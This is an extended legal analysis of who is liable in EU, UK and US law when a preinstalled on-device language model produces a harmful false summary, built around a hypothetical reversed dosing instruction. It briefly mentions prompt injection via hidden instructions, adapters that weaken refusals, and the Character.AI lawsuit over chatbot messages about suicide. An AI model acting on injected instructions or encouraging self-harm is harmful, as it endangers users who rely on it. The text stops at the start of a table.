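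Lena's reading seems better for summaries. The legislators expressly included AI systems, and if text output never counted, the directive would hardly apply to language models. But recital 13 gives no test for separating software from the information it produces. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a comment in the European Review of Private Law, also agrees with the result in *KRONE* but not with all of the Court's arguments. The Court of Justice will probably have to settle the question when a national court refers a case to it.

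### The damage and the companies liable for it

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Lena can claim her medical costs, lost wages and, as far as German law allows, compensation for pain and suffering. Only natural persons can claim, but they don't have to own the product. If Lena's father had read the summary on her phone and taken his own tablets wrongly as a result, he could claim for his injury.

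Under Article 8, Samsung is liable as the phone's manufacturer, including for a defective component within its control. Google is also liable, as the component's manufacturer, if its model made the phone defective. On an iPhone, Apple would be the manufacturer of both the phone and the component, and Google's liability would depend on what it contributed to Apple's models. A company that puts its name on a product also counts as its manufacturer, so a PC brand can be liable for a machine that a contractor built.

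Because Samsung and Google are based outside the EU, Lena can also sue whoever imported the product into the EU or acts as the manufacturer's authorised representative there, so she doesn't have to sue in Seoul or California. The shop is liable only if she asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to answer within a month. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace that appears to buyers to be the seller.

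### Evidence from a phone that keeps no log

Under Article 10, Lena still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is difficult with an on-device model because there is no server record of what it wrote. She has the pharmacist's message and perhaps a screenshot. An expert could run the message through the same version of the model, but it might produce a correct summary the second time. After an update, the phone keeps the old version for at most three days.

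Under Article 9, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant material that it has. She might request results from tests of how the model handles negation, earlier complaints about reversed instructions, and a list of changes between versions. Under recital 42, a company may also have to compile a new document. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

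Lena has good reason to sue both Samsung and Google, because the directive's disclosure rules apply only to the parties to the case. Recital 43 leaves disclosure by anyone else to national law. If she sued Samsung alone, she might not be able to get Google's tests, and Samsung might truthfully say that it had never seen them. Defendants can ask for evidence too, so Lena may have to hand over her phone.

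A court must presume that the product was defective, unless the company proves otherwise, if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the product breached a safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred, or if there was an "obvious malfunction" in normal use. The safety-rule ground links the claim to duties that apply before anyone is hurt. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Lena could compare the message with the summary and argue that the malfunction is just as obvious. Google would answer that language models sometimes make errors even when working normally, so an error is not a malfunction like an exploding bottle.

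If none of these applies, Article 10(4) may still help claimants who face excessive difficulty because a case is technically complex. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as an example. Lena would only have to show that a defect was likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability, and she would not have to explain how Gemini Nano works. What counts as excessive is unclear, and Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, according to Reed Smith. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

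A court can presume a causal link between a reversed dosing instruction and an overdose, since an overdose is the kind of harm one would expect from that error. But Lena also has to convince the court that she read the summary and acted on it. Her claim may fail, however bad the model is, if the phone's records show that she opened the full message an hour before taking the tablets.

### Defences

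Article 11 lets a company escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence will rarely work when a summary drops a "not", because researchers have long known that language models distort what they summarise. Member states can restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland excludes it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

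Google has a defence that Samsung lacks. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. If Samsung required the model to summarise every message in seven words, Google could blame that limit. The defence would fail if the model dropped negations at any length. Lena could try to avoid the defence by suing Google as the manufacturer of a separate software product, though a court might still apply it.

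Either company could argue that Lena was partly at fault for not opening a message from her pharmacist. Under Article 13, a court can then reduce her compensation or refuse it. The argument is weak if the screen presented the summary as a substitute for the message, and stronger if it displayed a warning to check medical information. Mistakes by third parties don't reduce her compensation, so the companies would still owe Lena the full amount if the pharmacist had worded the message confusingly.

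### Joint liability and recourse between companies

Suppose the court sets Lena's damages at €40,000 and finds both companies liable. Under Article 12 they are jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the whole sum from either one, even if the other cannot pay. She does not need to know whose engineers made the mistake.

If Samsung pays, it can seek a contribution from Google under Article 14. National law and their contract determine how much each company bears. If a court put 70 percent of the responsibility on Google, Samsung would recover €28,000 and bear €12,000. The contract might instead put the entire cost on one company, but its terms are not public.

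Such a contract cannot reduce what Lena receives. Article 15 bars companies from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person, whether in a user agreement, a warranty or a feature's small print. Google's statement that app developers are "solely responsible" may matter in a dispute with a developer, but it is no defence against Lena's claim. Samsung's refusal to guarantee the accuracy of Galaxy AI is no defence either, though a court could consider it as part of how Samsung presented the feature.

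### A PC with Microsoft's model and an outside app

Now suppose Lena reads the message on a Lenovo laptop, in a one-person company's app that uses Microsoft's preinstalled model. The app is a product, and its developer is the manufacturer. Because the developer chose to connect the app to the model, they are liable for defects in the model as well as the app.

Microsoft is liable as the model's manufacturer if the model is defective. Publishing the weights under an open licence, as Microsoft did for Aion Instruct, would not exempt the copy it supplies as part of Windows, because the exemption covers only open-source software supplied outside a business. Lenovo sold the laptop under its own name with Windows installed, so it can also be liable for a defective model, even though it can't inspect or repair the model. Lenovo would not be liable if the fault were only in the app, because letting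 customers install programs does not mean it consents to each one.

Much therefore depends on where the fault lies. As with an adapter, an expert could look for it by comparing the model's output with and without the app's prompt.

The app developer, the smallest company involved, has the weakest position. Lena could collect all €40,000 from the developer, who would then have to pursue Microsoft for its share. Article 12 lets a small software company agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not recover compensation from the small company. But this protects a small supplier only when its software goes into someone else's product, so it doesn't help a small developer who builds on Microsoft's product.

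### A fault that an update introduces

The model on Lena's Samsung phone might have worked well until Google updated it six months after she bought the phone. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they placed the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect comes from software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control.

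Google supplied the update, so it clearly had control. Samsung sold a phone designed to accept Google's updates, and under recital 18 a manufacturer keeps control when it consents to another company updating its product. The definition does not require Samsung to approve each version, so Samsung would probably be liable for the change even though it could not have stopped it and may never have seen the new version.

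If Google fixed the fault a week later, the fix alone would not prove the earlier version was defective. This rule seems sensible, since companies would otherwise have a reason to delay fixes.

The new rules may also cover a product from before December 2026 if it receives a substantial modification or update after that date, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Where product safety law has no test of its own for what counts as substantial, Article 4 sets two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard or increase the risk. Replacing a phone's summariser with an assistant that recommends medicines might meet both conditions, but a routine correction would not.

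Microsoft's switch from Phi Silica to Aion Instruct is a harder case because the new model does much the same work on laptops people already own. An owner could argue instead that Aion is a new software product, which Microsoft will not bring to ordinary PCs until January 2027. Microsoft could reply that it had already released the weights in November. Even if the owner won, only Microsoft would come under the new rules, and Lenovo's liability for the laptop would still depend on the old ones.

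### A fix that nobody issues

If the model dropped negations from the day Lena bought the phone, the defect was there from the start, and she does not need to show that anyone should have repaired it. A missing update matters when a product becomes unsafe later. For example, pharmacies might adopt a new abbreviation for "once a week" that the model reads as "once a day".

Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer cannot rely on the later-defect defence if the danger comes from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" that were within its control. Recital 51 is mostly about security holes, so a company could argue that the rule is limited to those. But the article's wording covers safety in general, which favours Lena.

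Recital 51 also says the directive does not require anyone to provide updates. Lena can be paid for her injury, but she cannot use the directive to make Google repair the model before someone else is hurt. If Google had issued a fix and Lena had ignored it, the companies could argue that installing it was beyond their control, or ask the court to reduce her compensation. That argument would be less fair if her phone had been offline since the fix came out.

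A manufacturer may remain liable after it stops supporting a phone. It keeps control as long as it "has the ability" to supply updates, and a company that stops sending them usually still could. Lena has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the phone reached the market, and ordinary updates do not restart that period. The maker of a phone with seven years of support could therefore still face claims for three years after support ends.

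### A headline that harms only a reputation

Finally, suppose the phone shortens "Police clear local teacher of theft" to "Local teacher of theft", and the teacher loses friends and private pupils. The software failed in much the same way as it did for Lena, but the teacher has no claim under the directive because Article 6 does not list damage to reputation. Under recital 24, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves either.

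The exception is illness. If the teacher developed depression that a doctor diagnosed and that could require treatment, it would count as personal injury. The teacher would then find it hard to prove that the summary caused the depression, because the harm would have come through how neighbours and employers reacted to the summary.

The same limit excludes much of the harm that preinstalled models are likely to cause. An applicant who misses out on a job because of a biased summary has no claim under the directive, and neither does someone whose private messages a thief copies from Recall. Someone whose AI assistant deletes their family photos does have a claim if recovering them costs money.

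### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims in which the victim must prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI produced. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, which left the new product liability rules as the EU's main no-fault regime for harm from AI, according to Wolf Theiss.

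The teacher must therefore rely on national law, such as defamation, or on data protection law if a company misused personal data. The result may depend on the country. If a summary drops the "not" from a bank's warning and the reader loses €3,000, German law rarely compensates purely financial losses outside a contract, while French law does so more readily. In both countries the reader would usually have to show which company was careless, without the disclosure rules and presumptions that help Lena.

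The abandoned directive would have given these people only limited help. Its disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems, which would probably not have included an ordinary message summariser. For other AI systems, a court could have presumed the causal link only if it found the link excessively difficult to prove, and the victim would still have had to prove the company's fault. The proposal also created no new right to compensation, so victims could not have recovered losses that German law does not cover.

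## The EU AI Act, product safety and consumer sales law

Lena can claim under the Product Liability Directive only after the false summary has put her in hospital. Other EU laws require companies to act earlier, by documenting a model, selling only safe products, fixing security flaws or supplying a phone that works as its buyer may expect. Different companies bear these duties, and only some of the duties apply when a model's output is false.

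| Law | Who owes the duty | To whom | Does it cover a false summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model | Only indirectly, through records of testing |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Mainly the manufacturer | Consumers and safety authorities | Yes, if it endangers health or safety |
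| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer of the device or software | Users and cybersecurity authorities | Only if an attacker can cause it |
| Sale of Goods Directive | The seller | The buyer | Yes, if the feature is worse than a buyer may expect |
| Digital Content Directive | The company that supplies an app | The consumer | Yes, if the consumer pays with money or personal data |

### When a small model counts as general-purpose

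The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and go into many different products. The Act sets no minimum size for these models, so the European Commission offers a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

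For ordinary language models, the guidelines use the common estimate of 6 × *P* × *D* operations, with *P* for the weights and *D* for the training tokens. The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per weight when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training corrects the weights. A model with 3 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations,

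which is nearly twice the threshold. Apple's AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights, but Apple has not published the number of tokens. The model would cross the threshold at about 5.6 trillion.

The guidelines include worked examples of real models without naming them. Two of them appear below with the 3-billion-weight illustration.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
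| Illustration | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Above |
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Below |
| Commission's Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Above |

Model A's figures match those Microsoft published for Phi-3-mini, and Microsoft has said that Phi Silica derives from Phi-3.5-mini, a slightly later model of the same size. Phi Silica may therefore fall below the threshold, although Model C, which is one-sixth its size, is above it. The guidelines allow estimates a 30 percent margin of error, but Model A's figure would still be just short of 10<sup>23</sup> if it were 30 percent higher. The Commission's draft had proposed a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup>, which Model A would have easily exceeded.

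Under the guidelines, a Microsoft model below the training threshold could still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. A model above the threshold doesn't qualify if it can only do something narrow, such as transcribing speech. Recital 98 of the Act also suggests that a model with at least a billion weights, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

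The Act's safety-testing duties for models begin at a much higher threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", and the provider must then test the model, including with adversarial prompts, and report serious incidents. Apple's Core Advanced has 20 billion weights but uses only a few billion at a time. Even if every weight counted in full, Apple would have had to train it on about 83 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

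The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its impact, and the number of users is one of the criteria. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the Commission is unlikely to designate a model that shortens messages, even if it is on hundreds of millions of phones.

### What the model's provider has to disclose

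The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU needs a representative there.

The technical documentation must describe how the provider tested the model and give the results. The AI Office could therefore see safety scores that Apple, Google and Microsoft have kept from the public. Under the guidelines, a model compressed by its provider is still the same model, so the provider can't leave the phone version out of its records by calling it a different one. But the Act does not prescribe particular safety tests for models below the systemic-risk level, so if Google never measured how often Gemini Nano omits the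 word "not", it has no result to report.

App developers are entitled to less information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must give them the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration instructions, and information about the data used for training and testing. The provider must supply this without being asked, and the information should allow developers to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations". The list does not include error rates, though the developer of an app that simplifies hospital letters could reasonably argue that they are needed to understand the model's limitations.

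Microsoft could also argue to such a developer that Phi Silica is not general-purpose, and point out that it was on the market before 2 August 2025, when these duties began. Providers of general-purpose models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the later date applies throughout a model's life, including to its updates. A model from a new large training run does not get this extra time. Gemini Nano 4 came out in July 2026, so if it is general-purpose, Google already owes developers this information.

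Aion Instruct, Phi Silica's replacement, is also new, but Microsoft released its weights under an open licence. The Act exempts such models from the documentation duties if the provider offers them free and publishes their architecture and instructions for use. Microsoft would still need a copyright policy and a training summary. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the optimised copy in Windows, which differs from the published one.

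Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original. By the same formula, a law firm that trained a Phi Silica adapter on 10 million tokens of its own letters would use about 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. A third of Model A's training computation is 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, over 100,000 times as much. Even a firm above the threshold would have to document only its own changes.

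The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this test. The rule spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how the change affects safety. A small adapter can weaken a model's refusals, and under the rules for models, the developer who trained it would not have to give anyone a record of that.

### Who is the provider on each device

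A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company does not have to charge for the model or have an office in the EU.

A company that builds its own model into its own product has these duties even if it never offers the model separately. Under recital 97 of the Act, putting such a product on the market counts as putting the model on the market too, so the company has duties for both. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this a legal fiction and says the guidelines don't explain its limits. Those limits hardly matter for Apple, because it also lets app developers use its on-device models.

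#### Apple's models

Apple is probably the provider of the models it built with Google. If Apple trained them itself and used only Gemini's answers, it is the provider because it developed them. If Google trained them on Apple's behalf, Apple is still the provider, because under the guidelines a company that commissions a model and markets it counts as its provider.

The result could differ if Google gave Apple a finished Gemini model and Apple retrained it. Google might then be the provider of the original model, with Apple responsible only for its changes, and only if the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model with 3 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, Apple would have to train on more than about 3.3 trillion tokens. But if Google had clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, Apple would be the provider even if it trained on fewer.

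Apple's public statements favour the simpler answer. Apple writes that "we significantly scaled pre-training" for the new models, which suggests that it ran the large training run itself. In September 2026 it also opened a web page with its AI Act documents (Godard, 2026, *Apple ouvre une page dédiée à l'AI Act européen*). The page offers a description of the model for developers, a summary of the training data and a complaint form for copyright holders. Apple would be unlikely to publish these for a model it considered Google's.

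But the page covered only AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's servers. According to Apple, its cloud and on-device models began from the same foundation, so it would be odd if Apple were the provider of only the cloud model. Apple may not have finished the documents for the on-device models, or it may believe that they are not general-purpose, though that is hard to accept for Core Advanced, which writes text, understands images and produces speech.

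Apple's dispute with the EU over Siri was not about the model's safety, by either side's account. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* announced in June 2026 that the new Siri would not come to iPhones and iPads there with version 27, but would come to Macs. The Commission said Apple had asked for an exemption from rules on working with competitors' products and had not received one, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations* (2026).

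Three facts that would determine Apple's position are not public: whether the shared foundation contains Google's weights, how many tokens each model was trained on, and what the contract allows each company to do in the EU.

#### Gemini Nano on a Samsung phone

Under the AI Act, Google is the provider of Gemini Nano because it develops the model and offers it under its own name. If Samsung builds a summary feature on Gemini Nano, Samsung is the provider of an AI system, the Act's term for the working product around a model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that duties can apply to both models and systems. An ordinary summary feature is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so Samsung has no duty under the Act to test its accuracy.

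Samsung does have to consider the Act's rules on marking machine-generated text. These exempt tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of the user's input. A faithful summary might be exempt, but one that reverses a pharmacist's instruction clearly changes the meaning. The rules concern a text's origin rather than its accuracy, so a false summary complies with them if it is properly marked.

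Outsiders often can't tell whether a Galaxy AI feature uses Google's model or Samsung's. If it uses a general-purpose model that Samsung trained, Samsung must also meet the duties for the model. If Samsung only adds its own adapter to Gemini Nano, it would almost certainly stay below the one-third threshold.

#### Phi Silica on a Dell PC

Microsoft develops Phi Silica and supplies it with Windows, so it is the provider of both the model and any Windows feature that uses it. The AI Act gives sellers duties mainly for high-risk systems, so Dell, which sells the computer, has almost no duties under the Act unless it adds its own assistant. It is unclear whether Phi Silica counts as a general-purpose model.

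### The code of practice and the Commission's powers

Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google and Microsoft as signatories, but not Apple, Samsung, Dell or Lenovo. Dell and Lenovo have little reason to sign if their only role is to sell computers with Microsoft's model preinstalled.

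The Commission will focus on whether Google and Microsoft follow the code. Apple has to show that it complies by other means, such as comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. A company's decision whether to sign the code is weak evidence of how safe a phone's model is, because the code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. For Gemini Nano, the relevant chapters are transparency and copyright.

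Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its powers over small models are limited. It can order a provider to complete its documentation, but it can order safety measures under these rules only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk.

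App developers have a formal right to complain to the AI Office about a model's provider. The developer of the hospital-letter app could complain if Microsoft or Google withheld information that the company was required to provide. This right may be more useful to the developer than its contract, which the supplier wrote.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also changed who supervises finished products. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility where one company or group of companies makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. This has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

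The AI Office therefore supervises Apple's summaries if the model behind them is general-purpose. For a Samsung feature that uses Gemini Nano, the AI Office supervises Google's model and a national regulator supervises the feature. If Samsung switched to its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise both. A phone owner has no way to know which authority is responsible, and neither would check whether the summaries are accurate.

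### The General Product Safety Regulation

General product safety rules come closer to Lena's problem. Since 13 December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has required consumer products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use. The AI Act's recitals describe it as a "safety net" for AI products that are not high-risk.

Article 6 of the regulation lists factors for judging whether a product is safe, including its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". A phone's language model evolves because the supplier replaces it, though it normally does not learn from the phone's owner. A risk assessment that covered only the model installed at sale would soon be out of date.

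Samsung owes this duty for a Samsung phone and Dell for a Dell laptop, because the manufacturer is the company that markets the product under its name. Importers and shops have lesser duties. The regulation less clearly covers a program that a consumer downloads separately, such as Chrome, because it defines a product as an "item" without mentioning software.

Phones and laptops also come under older EU rules for radio equipment, which cover matters such as electric shock and interference. As a result, many of the regulation's detailed duties for manufacturers do not apply to them. Its basic safety requirement still covers risks that the older rules leave out, which seem to include a false dosing instruction. Its rules on accidents and recalls also still apply.

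If Lena tells Samsung that its summary put her in hospital, Samsung has to report the accident to the authorities without undue delay, provided that the phone caused it. When the model runs on the device, this duty depends heavily on users reporting accidents, because otherwise neither Samsung nor Google would see the false summary. Lena's pharmacist or doctor may never learn that a phone was involved.

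In a recall, the manufacturer must contact every affected customer it can identify and normally offer a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. A recall of millions of phones over a faulty summariser is unlikely, because a software update can switch the feature off. Apple's voluntary suspension of news summaries in January 2025 is a more realistic model. A regulator could demand a similar suspension if a feature kept garbling medical messages.

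The regulation covers only health and safety. Under its recitals, health includes mental health, so a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm could make a product unsafe. The regulation does not help the teacher whom a summary wrongly called a thief, or a reader who loses money because of a garbled bank warning.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security holes in connected devices and software. It places duties on whoever markets the product, such as Samsung for a phone, Microsoft for Windows and Google for Chrome. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027.

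The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products sold before then. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller report. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

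A false summary of an honest message is not a vulnerability, because no attacker is involved. A false summary could be one if someone hid instructions in a document to make the model leave out a warning. Microsoft lists this kind of attack among the main weaknesses of Aion Instruct. If criminals began using it against people's PCs, Microsoft might have to report it within a day, but this Act would not require a report if the model dropped warnings on its own.

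The Act could also change disputes like the one over Recall. Microsoft decided that Hagenah's method of copying Recall data was not a vulnerability, because the software was working as documented. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a documented weakness can fit that definition. A researcher's demonstration alone doesn't trigger the reporting duty, but real thefts using the same method could.

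From December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They will have to provide security updates free and, where technically feasible, separately from new features. Apple currently delivers new language models with new system versions. If an old model had an exploitable vulnerability, Apple might have to fix it for owners who did not want the latest version of iOS.

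Device makers such as Samsung and Dell will also have to check the security of components they take from other companies, including software they do not control, and report any vulnerability they find to the component's maker. This duty covers only security, so Dell would not have to check whether Phi Silica writes accurate summaries.

Once a security hole is known, these rules are much stricter than any that apply to wrong output. The company must report the hole by a deadline and keep fixing such problems for a minimum number of years. No comparable deadline applies to a model that regularly reverses dosing instructions, unless it counts as a dangerous product under the product safety rules.

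### What the seller owes the buyer

Consumer sales law places the duty on the shop that sold the device, which may know nothing about language models. Under the Sale of Goods Directive of 2019, a seller is liable to a consumer if the goods do not conform to the contract or lack the qualities that buyers can reasonably expect, including functionality and security. The rules cover software that comes with the sale and that the device needs for its functions. The recitals give a phone's preinstalled alarm and camera apps as examples.

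A summary feature that came with Lena's phone should count in the same way, especially if the advertising mentioned it. If the phone regularly reversed the meaning of her messages, she could take it back to the shop and ask for a repair, even if she had not been injured.

It is hard to show what a buyer may expect. This depends on how other phones of the same type perform and on public statements by the seller and the manufacturer. If summaries on every such phone reverse the meaning of one message in 10,000, an owner can hardly claim that hers is abnormal. Her case is stronger if the error happens weekly on her phone but rarely on others, or if the advertising promised dependable summaries.

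To exclude an expected quality, the seller must tell the buyer about the specific shortcoming before the sale, and the buyer must accept it expressly and separately. A warning that AI can make mistakes therefore does not automatically protect the seller. A notice that first appears when the owner sets up the phone at home comes too late to exclude a quality, though it may still affect what people generally expect from such features.

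The seller is liable for at least two years from delivery. If a fault appears in the first year, the law presumes it was there from the start, and member states may extend this presumption to two years. A later directive on repair adds a year of liability if the buyer chooses to have the product repaired. Member states had to apply that directive from 31 July 2026.

The seller must also make sure the buyer receives the updates needed to keep the device in conformity, for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect. This is the clearest duty in EU law to correct an ordinary error in a preinstalled model. A phone shop cannot retrain Gemini Nano, so it has to ask Samsung, which has to ask Google. Lena has no direct claim against either company under this directive, but national law gives the shop a claim against the company in the supply chain that caused the problem.

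If nobody repairs the phone within a reasonable time, Lena can ask for part of the price back, or cancel the sale if the fault is more than minor. An unreliable summariser might reduce the value of a €900 phone by 3 percent, entitling her to €27. Few people would argue with a shop over that amount, but the same reduction for a million buyers would total €27 million. The incentive to repair the model therefore depends on consumer groups or regulators acting for many buyers at once.

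When someone buys from Apple's own store, Apple is the seller, the manufacturer and the company that updates the model, so it cannot refer the customer to another company.

A related law, the Digital Content Directive, covers apps that a consumer gets separately from the device. It makes the company that supplies the app liable, even if the error came from a preinstalled model that the app uses. The directive applies only if the consumer pays or provides personal data beyond what the app needs to work. It therefore gives no rights to users of a free app that runs entirely on the phone and collects no data, even though such apps are the most private.

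The Digital Content Directive also lets consumers cancel if the supplier's changes make an app noticeably worse, but this right does not cover software sold as part of a device. If Aion Instruct writes worse summaries than Phi Silica did, a laptop owner would have to make the awkward argument that the seller, which had no say in Microsoft's update, failed to keep the laptop in conformity.

### The United Kingdom

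The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules for model providers. Most of the other duties have British counterparts. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit arrangements.

Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, goods do not conform to the contract if digital content included with them is faulty, so a British buyer could return a phone with an unreliable summariser to the shop, much as Lena could. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 require producers to supply only safe products, but they predate the iPhone and don't mention learning functions.

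British security rules in force since April 2024 ban easily guessed default passwords and require manufacturers to accept reports of security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The rules do not regulate what a model writes. They cover phones but not ordinary laptops, so they apply to a Galaxy S26 but not to most Copilot+ PCs.

For injuries, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the EU's old product liability directive. Someone in London with Lena's injury could therefore sue Samsung over the phone, but would have a much less certain claim against Google over the model. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, began a review of product liability that covers software and AI. It planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026, and Parliament would have to pass any change.

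## US law: Google as a component supplier and Apple's advertising

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. A patient hospitalized because of a phone's false summary would have to rely mainly on state law. Most states hold companies strictly liable for injuries from defective products, so the patient does not have to prove carelessness. But courts developed these rules in cases about cars, machines and food, and they still disagree about whether software is a product.

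No US court seems to have ruled on an injury from a preinstalled model. The closest guidance comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot that ran on servers. *Landsheft v. Apple* concerned AI on phones and led to a $250 million settlement, but the buyers complained about missing features, not about anything a model had written.

### The allegations against Character.AI and Google

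Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell downloaded Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones* and became withdrawn. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters.

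Garcia sued Google as well as the app's maker, Character Technologies. Character Technologies' two founders had worked at Google on an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, which Google declined to release in 2021 for safety reasons. They left that November to start the company. According to Garcia, the model behind the app began at Google, and from 2023 Google supplied the chips that ran it. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its technology, and Google rehired both founders.

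The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case before anyone had presented evidence, so she had to treat these allegations as true. On 21 May 2025 she let the case continue. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

### Faulty design or harmful words

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Conway observed that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, but may treat the software that delivers them as a product. In an earlier Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app distracted the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design rather than the information in it.

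Garcia complained about both the app's content and its design. She objected to the chatbots' sexual messages and remarks about suicide, and also to the lack of an age check, the imitation of human mannerisms and the missing filter for indecent material. Judge Conway allowed the product liability claims only as far as they arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design faults.

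That last step could turn almost any complaint about a model's words into a complaint about design. Suppose a phone's summary drops the "not" from a pharmacist's message, as in Lena's case. The patient could blame the lack of a check for missing negations, which is a design choice. The supplier could answer that the complaint is still about a false sentence, however the patient describes its cause.

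The company also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway was "not prepared" to accept this so early in the case, because the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model express anything. She left the question open, so another supplier could make the same argument.

The law professor Eric Goldman was unimpressed. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that the judge had been "flummoxed" by the tragic facts, the novelty of the technology and her uncertainty about it.

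### When a component supplier is liable

The claim against Google relied partly on section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that many state courts follow. Under it, a supplier is liable if its component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. A supplier can also be liable for a sound component if it "substantially participates" in building the component into the finished product, and the combination is defective and causes the harm. A company that sells good brake pads is therefore not liable merely because a carmaker puts them on a vehicle too heavy for them.

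Conway wrote that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app itself, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Conway found this enough to allege substantial participation. She contrasted it with a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court found only normal cooperation.

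The point about computing services is the weaker part of this reasoning, because the app also needed electricity, and that does not make the power company one of its designers. Conway answered elsewhere in the order that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

Google's role in a Samsung phone is easier to establish because nobody disputes that Google makes Gemini Nano. The table applies section 5 to four situations, assuming a court treats a model as a product or component.

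| Situation | Google's likely position |
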